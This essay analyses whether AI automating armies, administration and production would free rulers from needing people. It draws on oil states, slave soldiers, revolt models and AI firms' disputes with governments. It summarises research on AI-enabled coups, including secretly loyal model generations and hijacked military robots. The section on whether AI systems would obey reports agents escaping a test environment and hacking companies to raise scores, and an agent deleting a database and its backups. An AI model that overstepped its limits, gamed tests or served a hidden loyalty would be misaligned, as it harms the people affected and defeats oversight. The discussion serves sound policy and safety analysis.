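Some AI papers have dropped this distinction. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. A high average income can hide a poor majority, but Oman would not have had such low child mortality if most of its citizens were destitute. The claim is much closer to the truth for Venezuela, where a 2021 survey by universities found about three-quarters of people in extreme poverty. But Venezuela's oil production had collapsed by then, so it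 shows what can happen when a badly run oil state loses its income.

Migrant workers do most of the private sector's work in the Gulf, yet they have the weakest position there. They have far fewer rights than citizens and usually much lower pay, even though many citizens have undemanding government jobs. Governments can also deport migrants who strike. Economic usefulness is therefore not what makes rulers generous. Being needed gives migrants little protection, as was true of Black workers in the American South. The contrast with citizens also suggests that people could keep an income after their work had lost its value, if they had some other hold over the ruler.

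Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers often provided for their populations because they feared revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and he fought it with British and Iranian help while building schools and clinics. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that it offers much comfort. A ruler who buys off his opponents can return to repression later, and they expect AI to help him find plotters early and defeat an uprising with drones. If they are right about the drones, the generosity of Gulf rulers would not be repeated under AI, because rulers would no longer have to fear revolt.

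Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when the essays appeared. But when Norway found its first large oilfield in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that oil discoveries made most countries less democratic but did little harm to those that were already quite democratic. The rich democracies building AI today resemble Norway in 1969 more than Equatorial Guinea. However, about 70% of Norway's government revenue still comes from sources other than oil, so its politicians have never governed a population they did not need.

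AI income would also come from different sources than oil income. Most oil states sell to foreigners, and a ruler who loses those buyers loses his income, as happened in Iraq under United Nations sanctions in the 1990s. AI could produce goods and services at home, and much of the tax would then come from domestic companies. If paying tax brings influence over a government, those companies would gain that influence.

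The largest difference between oil and AI is that AI can carry out orders. The shah of Iran could pay soldiers to stand over oil workers with bayonets, but he could not make the workers produce enough, and in the end his army would not save him. AI might both run the pumps and guard them. Oil states are therefore good evidence of how rulers act when they do not need taxes, but they provide very little evidence of what would happen if rulers did not need soldiers.

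## Why replacing all three kinds of cooperation at once would be different

Long before AI, many rulers tried to stop depending on their own subjects as soldiers. They bought or hired outsiders instead, but these outsiders often became a new threat to the rulers.

In 1239 most of al-Salih Ayyub's troops deserted him, but his slave soldiers, or mamluks, stayed. He became sultan of Egypt the next year and bought many more, mostly Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to him. He died in November 1249, during a French crusade. By May 1250 his mamluks had beaten the crusaders and then killed his son and heir, who had been promoting his own favourites over them. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

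The Ottoman sultans had slave infantry, the Janissaries, whom they took as boys from Christian families in the Balkans. In 1622 Janissaries overthrew and killed Osman II, who reportedly planned to replace them. Mahmud II spent years winning over religious scholars and the artillery before he destroyed the corps in 1826. His gunners shelled the Janissaries' barracks, and afterwards he depended on the gunners and on a new army.

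In 68, Rome's Praetorian Guard replaced Nero without violence by abandoning him for a rival, as Gunitsky (2026) notes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* In 193, the guards killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who lasted about nine weeks. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a frontier army, dismissed the guards and replaced them with his own legionaries.

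Some foreign guards were more loyal. Gunitsky thinks the Varangians, the northern Europeans who guarded the Byzantine emperors, stayed loyal because only the emperors protected them. But he concludes that rulers who stop depending on one group of people always come to depend on another, and he expects the same with AI.

All these rulers replaced people with other people, who could also refuse. They replaced only soldiers, while Egyptian peasants still grew the crops that paid for the mamluks and clerks still kept the tax records. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on long-term policy at OpenAI but was giving his own views, argues that AI could remove both limits. He says autonomous machines could supply a state's force, data centres could provide its revenue, and software could do much of its administration.

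### Multiplying or averaging

A simple calculation shows why replacing all three kinds of cooperation could matter far more than replacing one. Suppose that everybody refuses to cooperate. Let *f*, *a* and *e* be the shares of normal fighting, administration and production that continue anyway. If each function is useless without the other two, the ruler's remaining power is the product of the shares:

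power = *f* × *a* × *e*

When people do nearly all the work, each share might be 0.1, and a general refusal would leave the ruler with a thousandth of his normal power. Automating a function might raise its share to 0.9. The table compares multiplying the shares with averaging them.

| Functions automated | Shares | Power if multiplied | Power if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
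| One | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Two | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.90 |

If the contributions of the three functions are multiplied, a ruler who has automated two of them still loses more than 90% of his power when people refuse to cooperate. Automating the third accounts for about 89% of the total gain from automating all three. If the contributions are averaged instead, each function automated adds about the same amount, 0.27.

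Multiplying the functions makes sense when they depend on each other, as when Iran's oil strike left the army short of fuel. If one function can substitute for another, averaging is more suitable. Abu Dhabi, for example, used oil money to hire a foreign battalion, and oil money also helped pay for Kuwait's liberation.

One way to choose between the two assumptions is to set one share to zero. If a ruler has no armed force but the other two shares are 0.9, multiplication gives him no power and averaging gives him 0.6. Few rulers survive the loss of all their soldiers and police, so multiplication is usually closer to the truth for force. For production, the better assumption depends on how long the refusal lasts. The Chinese government did not need that month's factory output to clear Tiananmen Square, but a government that cannot collect taxes or buy fuel for a year will struggle to pay its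 troops.

The numbers are invented, but the choice of assumption affects how much we can learn from the history of technology. Machine guns, aircraft and oil each replaced part of one function, and rulers still needed people. We would expect that under the multiplication assumption, so these cases are weak evidence that replacing all three functions would also change little. They also don't show that it would change a lot, since nobody has observed all three being replaced.

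Multiplication also weakens the strong claim that rulers could do without people altogether. Suppose the machines need repairs, and only a tenth of the repair work continues when people refuse to do it. Multiplying 0.729 by 0.1 gives about 0.073, so one overlooked dependence on people would remove most of what the ruler had gained. But only the people who do the repairs would have this leverage.

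### When a revolt would pay

How much a ruler loses when people refuse to cooperate is only part of what matters, because people also have to decide whether to rebel. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory Garfinkel used, treat that decision as a comparison of incomes. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, so that everybody else gets 1 − θ. A revolution destroys a share μ of the economy, and the rebels divide the remaining 1 − μ among themselves. They gain from revolting if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which means that θ is greater than μ.

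Suppose national income is 100, and a revolution would destroy 60 of it and leave the other 40 to everyone but the rich. If the rich now take 50, everyone else has 50 and would lose 10 by revolting. If the rich take 80, everyone else has 20 and would gain 20 by revolting.

This condition assumes that the revolt succeeds. Let *p* be the chance of success, and assume that rebels who fail end up with nothing. Revolt then pays if

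*p* × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

When the rich take 80 and the chance of success is 0.3, rebels can expect 0.3 × 40, or 12, which is less than the 20 they already have. So the threat to the ruler disappears, even though the country is just as unequal. The threat would return if the chance of success rose above one half.

AI that replaced only workers would shift income from wages to the owners of machines, which raises θ. This would put more pressure on rulers to share the gains or grant new rights. AI that replaced soldiers and police would reduce *p*, so rulers could safely keep more. In this example, they would have to leave everyone else at least 40 if a revolt were certain to succeed, 12 if its chance of success were 0.3, and 2 if its chance were 0.05.

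A ruler with strong but imperfect machines would still risk a revolt by taking too much. If the rich took 95, everyone else would have only 5, while a 30% chance of getting 40 would be worth 12. Automation might also make a revolution less destructive, because rebels who captured the controls of an automated economy could keep it running without the old managers and engineers. If that cut μ from 0.6 to 0.2, a revolt with a 30% chance of success would be worth 24, which is more than the 20 people have when the rich take 80.

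On the other hand, rebels who fail often lose their freedom or their lives, which is much worse than losing their income. Each person would also prefer others to take the risk. Revolts are therefore rarer than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that elites share power because they fear revolt, which von Knebel doubts.

Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that frightened elites gave people the vote instead of just money because people would not trust a promise of payments. The rich could take the money back once the crowds went home, but a vote is harder to withdraw. If AI permanently reduced the chance of a successful revolt, rulers would rarely face a threat serious enough to make them give up power in this way.

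### A sudden seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues argue that machines might become able to do all three kinds of work at around the same time, because once AI can do the research that improves AI, its abilities could advance quickly across many fields, including weapons design, hacking, persuasion and public administration. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working day and night. If a few executives or officials kept the best systems to themselves, they could have more skilled help than any government has ever had.

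Their paper describes several ways for a small group to use this advantage. In one scenario, a government facing a foreign rival hurries to buy military robots. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company tells his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation passes this loyalty on to its successors, and the military eventually buys one of them. A group could also design its own weapons with AI or hack into the army's existing robots.

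Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. A coup may therefore need much less automation than a stable dictatorship. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, explains that scholars model coups as coordination games, like a soldier's decision whether to refuse an order. Machines would not wait to see what others did, and a few thousand of them in the capital might convince human officers that the coup had already succeeded.

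The new ruler would then have to keep power despite strikes and obstruction by officials. The multiplication model is more relevant to this stage. Davidson and colleagues expect him to use AI to replace strikers and officials, and eventually the people who helped him.

Competition between AI companies is one obstacle to this plan. Cotra (2026) says in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capabilities. A would-be dictator could not count on his rivals being helpless. But Cotra considers the situation precarious, especially if AI starts to accelerate its own development, because a lead of a few months might then give a much bigger advantage.

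Physical production is probably a greater obstacle. AI might design a better drone in a day, but somebody would still have to build the factories, obtain the materials and test the drone. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They concede that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at every task. Hacking existing weapons would avoid building new factories, but this would work only in a country whose military had already deployed many autonomous weapons.

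Estimates of when this might happen vary widely. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He mainly worries about AI systems taking control for themselves, but a person who controlled such systems could use the same abilities. The older survey that 80,000 Hours cites put full automation decades away.

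### A gradual loss of influence

Most people could also lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. AI could weaken both protections without any sudden advance in its abilities.

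In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what is produced. If AI did the work, ordinary people would have less to spend, unless governments gave them money or they owned shares in the machines. Companies would then have less reason to produce what those people wanted.

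Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen even if nobody intends it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster company that lets AI decide. Copying an AI system takes far less time than training a person, and employers owe no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Students may avoid professions they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer skilled people and making AI more necessary. Companies that grow rich from AI could also lobby against laws that protect human workers, so people who lost economic influence would lose political influence too.

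In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment requires much more to go wrong, since governments would have to fail to share even a small part of a very large income.

Kulveit and colleagues think much of the lost influence could pass to AI systems, in which case rulers would lose power too. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, described a version in which a few people gain that influence instead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined elections continuing, with candidates competing to offer the most generous benefits. In this scenario, voters are content because they are getting richer, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes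 what people believe.

This process might not succeed, because it would be slow. People would still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike for much of it, and Boix expects elected politicians to help those whom AI harms. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their new wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Wealthy industries have often delayed regulation in this way, but many eventually lost, so resistance could still succeed, though it would be difficult.

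Their explanation of why societies serve people also gives too much weight to being needed. They say these systems have remained aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". But the influence of British pensioners and the weak position of migrants in the Gulf suggest that votes and legal rights matter apart from labour, even if they are harder to defend without it.

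Past automation did not push people out of the economy either. The American labour share has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through tractors, assembly lines and computers. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines automated only narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move into more complex work, which AI may also be able to do. But even narrow machines can cause a long decline in labour's share, as they did in Britain's early factories, and the share there took decades to recover.

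Some human work would probably survive. The EuroSafeAI author expects it to survive in professions that the law protects, such as medicine, and in work that customers want a person to do, such as care or religious ministry. These jobs would provide incomes, but not always leverage. A nurses' strike could harm a government within days, while a ruler could ignore a strike by clergy for much longer.

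### If AI replaces the three groups years apart

Fighting, administration and production may not be automated at the same time. Software already drafts officials' letters, while ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies. Davidson and colleagues write that full automation "won't happen overnight". They argue that AI's abilities could arrive together, but armies, ministries and companies would adopt them at different speeds.

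If multiplication is the right assumption, a general refusal would leave the ruler with less than a tenth of his power until he had automated the last function. People could use that time to bargain for lasting protections. One proposal in *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* is to require approval from several parties before AI systems take any major action.

How much people could win would depend on whom AI replaced first. If it replaced workers first, inequality would rise while soldiers could still refuse to fire, which is when the revolt condition puts the most pressure on rulers. If it replaced soldiers first, workers could still strike but would have little chance of overthrowing their rulers. They might then get better wages but no political rights, as Saudi oil workers did in the 1950s.

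The few people a ruler still needed might also use their leverage only for themselves. The Janissaries resisted reform largely to protect their own privileges, whereas Belgian strikers in 1893 demanded the vote for every man. A ruler could easily afford to pay a few thousand indispensable technicians or guards well, especially if the ruler no longer had to pay anybody else.

A gap of several years would therefore contradict the premise that AI replaces all three kinds of cooperation at once, and it would give people a real chance to respond. But if they did not respond, the ruler would end up in the same position.

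### How likely is control by a very small group?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (26 November 2026), the LessWrong user nonplus estimated a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that AI far more capable than humans arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The estimate would be lower for anyone who doubts either assumption. If there were only an even chance that both hold, for example, this risk would be about 11 or 12%.

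Most of the 23% comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Scenarios that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. nonplus considers them less likely because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could notice its growing power and has the means to stop it.

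According to nonplus, these figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a scenario into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but small disagreements about each step can change the total a lot. A plan that needs four independent steps has a 24% chance of success if each step has a 70% chance, and a 6% chance if each has a 50% chance.

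Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, but also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise claims about catastrophe and recommends examining the pathways and the assumptions behind the numbers. nonplus sets out the pathways, and the comparison between them is probably more useful than the total, because readers can debate the reason for rating governments as more dangerous than companies, for instance, but have no reasoning to debate in "23%" alone.

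The 23% estimate also measures something narrower than ordinary people's loss of leverage. It would not include a regime run by 10,000 officials and shareholders, even though everyone else in the country might be as powerless as under a group of 25.

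## Whom a ruler with AI would still depend on

A ruler who had automated his army, ministries and factories would still need people to make chips, generate electricity, run data centres and maintain the software. Gunitsky and Schneier therefore expect him to exchange one set of indispensable people for another. How much his need for them would protect everyone else depends on how many there are, how easily he could replace them, whether they could act together, and whether they want what the public wants.

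### Engineers as a palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers who maintain a ruler's AI "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards. The ruler cannot judge the engineers' work, yet he relies on it to know what is happening in his country. They influence which threats the system flags, whom the police arrest and what the ruler is told. Gunitsky imagines another mutiny like that of June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's column came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow in a day. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail.

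The main evidence that rulers already worry about losing technical specialists comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When President Putin ordered mobilisation that September, IT workers received full waivers. Gunitsky argues that even if an AI system needs only a few engineers, the government had to keep the whole pool, because it could not know in advance which ones it would need or train replacements quickly.

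That explanation is plausible, but Russia's banks, telephone networks and arms makers also needed programmers, and the government would have wanted to keep them even if it had no AI. The concessions show that skilled people can win benefits by threatening to leave. Leaving is also easier than mutiny, because an engineer can emigrate without his colleagues. In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left and not returned. Those who stayed won cheaper mortgages and protection from the draft for themselves, but the war continued.

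A forum essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, predicts that the most effective countries will need a four- or five-digit number of exceptionally skilled AI engineers, and that everyone else will be useful at best for "manufacturing legitimacy". That range is too wide to be very informative, but even 99,999 engineers would be a small group compared with an army or a civil service. A ruler could have two teams of engineers check each other, as many dictators do with rival intelligence services, but this would require more engineers, and the teams' warnings would sometimes contradict each other.

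### Chips, electricity and data centres

Making advanced chips takes far more people than maintaining software, and those people are harder to replace. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and employs more than 80,000 people. It depends on ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees that is the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. A ruler elsewhere could not reproduce either company within a few years, however much he spent.

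Governments have used this leverage more than the companies' workers have. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and American suppliers withdrew engineers from some of those factories within days. The restrictions slowed China's chip makers, but in 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China.

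Cutting off a ruler's chip supply also works slowly, because the chips the ruler already has keep running. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59% of the original stock would still work after five years. Chip makers could therefore hold back a regime trying to keep up with its rivals over decades, but they could do almost nothing to stop a coup or a massacre planned for next week.

Electricity workers can act much faster. In May 1974 Protestant loyalists in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Workers at the power stations cut output, and the British army concluded that it could not run the stations without them. The government fell after two weeks. The power station workers had great leverage because they were few, hard to replace and well organised. But they used it to bring down a compromise that most of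 the elected assembly supported.

A ruler can reduce this risk by guarding data centres and giving them their own generators. A large data centre may need only a few hundred permanent staff, such as electricians and cooling technicians. They could shut the building down in minutes, but their skills are common enough for a government to find replacements in other industries. Data centre workers are also spread across separate sites, often working for different contractors, so they would find it harder to organise than the workers of one large power station.

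### Foreign suppliers and the June 2026 export order

Most autocracies cannot build leading AI systems and will have to rent them. For example, two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the flagship AI data centre of the United Arab Emirates. Gunitsky compares such companies to the foreign guards who protected Byzantine emperors. Their engineers have no ties to rival branches of the ruling family, so they are unlikely to join a palace coup. But the companies have to obey the US government, which could order them to cut off the ruler's access.

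The US government showed how quickly that could happen in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so the first accounts relied on Anthropic's description. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. This differs slightly from the outright ban that Gunitsky describes, but the effect was the same at first because Anthropic had no licence.

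Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, according to Schneier on Security, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to release them to certain trusted partners. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

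Few governments probably suffered much, because Anthropic had released Fable only three days before the order, and customers could use older models or competitors' models. A state that had run its tax office or police on Fable for years would have been much worse off. The order is also some evidence against the idea of digital praetorians, because it locked some of Anthropic's engineers out of the company's own models. In this case the government had the leverage and could decide which customers regained access first.

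If a ruler ran an open-weight model on his own chips, nobody abroad could switch it off. He might have to accept a less capable model. He would also need his own engineers to maintain it, which would bring back the domestic dependence that renting a foreign model was supposed to reduce.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A supplier can also refuse its own government. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic signed a contract with the US Defense Department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025, on condition that nobody used its technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and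 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, saying the measures could cost it "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the near term, according to Tom's Hardware.

District Judge Rita Lin first blocked the designation temporarily, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. In August she ruled for Anthropic on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims. She found that the government had acted to punish a critic, not because it had evidence that Anthropic could sabotage its model, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Gunitsky and Schneier think rulers should fear such sabotage from their engineers, so governments may well raise the possibility again in other disputes.

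The ruling did not settle the matter. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under another law. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official, Emil Michael, saying that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

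Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not keep the department from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk. If four companies could supply a suitable model and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 41% (0.8⁴), compared with 80% if there were only one supplier. Competition between AI companies therefore makes it harder for them to stop a government from seizing power, although it also makes it harder for any of them to seize power.

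EFF (2026), a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling but objected that Americans should not have to rely on "the whims of private companies" for protection from mass surveillance. It blamed Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. A company's restrictions may also fail to cover many of the uses that worry citizens. The Decoder noted that Claude reached classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. That did not violate either of Anthropic's restrictions.

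### What AI company staff have done with their leverage

AI company employees are better placed to act together than most of the other groups. They number in the thousands, many know one another, and AI companies compete to hire them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees thought the board had acted badly, but they also owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

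Staff have had less success restricting military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The employees had changed Google's conduct for several years, but had little effect on the Pentagon's capabilities.

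During Anthropic's dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to prevent this kind of replacement. Their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that the government was setting the companies against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A soldier who wonders whether the rest of his regiment will refuse orders has the same problem. By signing publicly, the employees tried to raise everyone's estimate of how many others would join.

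A larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. All 1,134 initial signatories, including Amodei, worked for companies developing leading AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gave a later count of 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who founded the rival company Safe Superintelligence.

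The AI company employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Despite that headline, they were asking for the means to slow down later if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and they were not threatening to stop work.

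According to the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. OpenAI had also paused some training that month, but Altman attributed the pause to a security incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies wanted help because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind, even though they might all prefer a slower race.

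The staff asked for help from the same government they might one day need to refuse. They seem to share the public's interest in avoiding a disaster. They are less certain to share the public's interest in spreading wealth and power, because most of them would get richer if their companies came to dominate the economy.

### Whether the AI systems would obey

The AI systems would be the ruler's most numerous subordinates. They might refuse unlawful orders, obey every order from one person, or do neither reliably.

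If one copy of an AI model refused an unlawful order, the others would probably refuse too, because copies of the same model tend to respond the same way and the threat of prison would not deter them. But whoever can retrain the model can also remove the refusal from every copy. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law to make the order legal. Louisiana removed most Black voters from the rolls largely through a new constitution in 1898, and a machine that followed the law would have turned those voters away.

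An AI system that obeyed only the dictator would need some way to recognise him. Anyone who stole his credentials, or held them while he was ill, could take over the army and the ministries together. He would also have to trust the people who built the system. Davidson and colleagues warn that they could have made it secretly loyal to somebody else.

Developers cannot yet guarantee either kind of obedience. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had left a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, apparently to score higher on a test. Schneier on Security describes an AI agent that hit an obstacle during a routine task at a company in April and, while trying to get past it, deleted the company's database and all the backups.

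Both systems were working on their assigned tasks in ways their users had not intended, and neither refused an order for the public's sake. A dictator would not want a guard that attacked targets he had not chosen, but such a guard would not make his subjects any safer. OpenAI was able to pause training after the July incident, whereas a ruler who expects a coup may use whatever system he has.

### Paying a few specialists, or replacing them

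Even if rulers always need somebody, they can buy the loyalty of a few specialists much more easily than that of a whole population. Paying 10,000 engineers $1 million each would cost $10 billion a year, less than a tenth of the spending King Abdullah promised Saudis in 2011. The engineers would not need to demand schools or elections for everyone else, because they could pay for their own children's schooling and move their families wherever they liked.

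Selectorate theory suggests, however, that a ruler who depends on a few skilled engineers could have to pay more for their loyalty. A ruler can pay supporters little when a challenger could easily do without them. If a million people could do a job and the ruler needs 10,000, someone who defects has only a 1% chance of keeping a place under the next ruler. If only 12,000 people have the skills, the chance is about 83%. Scarce engineers could therefore change sides at little risk, and a ruler would have to outbid his rivals to keep them. He would still have no reason to share anything with the rest of the country.

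A ruler could escape this bargaining if AI took over the engineers' work too. Gunitsky thinks AI systems will need engineers for the foreseeable future, but he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon be fully autonomous. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for the companies that build these systems, and their request for ways to slow automated AI development suggests many of them take this possibility seriously.

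Engineers would not lose their leverage all at once. An employer might use AI to do more research with the same staff, and a supervisor who can stop a project keeps some leverage even if AI does the work. But a ruler needs fewer supervisors than researchers, and could watch them more closely. The people who maintain chip factories and power stations would probably keep their leverage longer, because replacing them would take both better software and robots that can do repairs.

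## General-purpose technologies and who gained power from them

Rulers have adopted sweeping technologies before, and each time they came to depend on people who could make the new machines useful. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992; journal version 1995) set the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes inventors in other sectors more productive. Electric motors, for example, saved some energy but also let engineers design better factories. The criteria are loose. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) complained that other scholars' lists had grown to include lasers and mass production, and doubted that so many technological revolutions could have fit into history.

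A general-purpose technology's reliance on other people's inventions matters most for politics, because it means the technology achieves little by itself. It needs *complements*, which are the skills, organisations and equipment that make it useful. A ruler who owned every electric motor in a country would still need people to wire the factories, and those people could refuse.

### Rebuilding the factory around the electric motor

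Thomas Edison had a working light bulb in 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London a few years later. Yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took two more decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wrote this when companies had spent heavily on computers but economists could find little sign of it in productivity figures, and he argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

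The delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove belts and shafts on several floors, all at the same speed, according to History News Network's retelling of David's paper. Owners at first added electric motors to this system, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some fuel, but according to Devine (1983), engineers and entrepreneurs of the time agreed that the energy savings mattered less than the better factory organisation that came with electric power.

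That required "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine. According to David and Wright, factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey plants. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a steam factory that still worked. Most waited until the 1920s, when power had become cheaper and firms were building new plants anyway. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. For some thirty years before that, the gap had been below 1% a year.

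David attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity growth to electric motors. Higher wages also gave employers a reason to reorganise. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier.

The change raised the value of architects and electrical engineers who had learned the new designs by building them. David and Wright explain that it also made employers prize reliable workers who stayed for years, because a disruption did more damage in an electrified plant. In principle this gave factory workers more leverage, but American union membership fell in the 1920s. Workers used that leverage in December 1936, when a few thousand of them occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and halted most of the company's production. The governor sent the National Guard but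 refused to use it to evict them, and after 44 days the company recognised their union. The workers needed an organisation and soldiers who did not evict them, as well as a factory that was easy to stop.

### Railways, power grids and computers

| Technology | Who controlled it | Who had to run it | Who gained influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways | Factory owners, railway companies, some governments | Miners, engine drivers, signalmen, mechanics | Industrialists and central governments, then organised miners and railway workers |
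| Electricity | Private utilities, cities, national governments | Power station staff, electricians, engineers | Utilities and manufacturers, then small groups of workers who could cut the supply |
| Computing | Makers of hardware and software, later cloud companies | Programmers, technicians, chip makers | Software companies, graduates, agencies that hold data |

Owners gained first in all three cases. In early industrial Britain, wages stagnated for decades while factory owners grew rich. Workers gained influence later, mainly where a few of them could shut down something everyone used.

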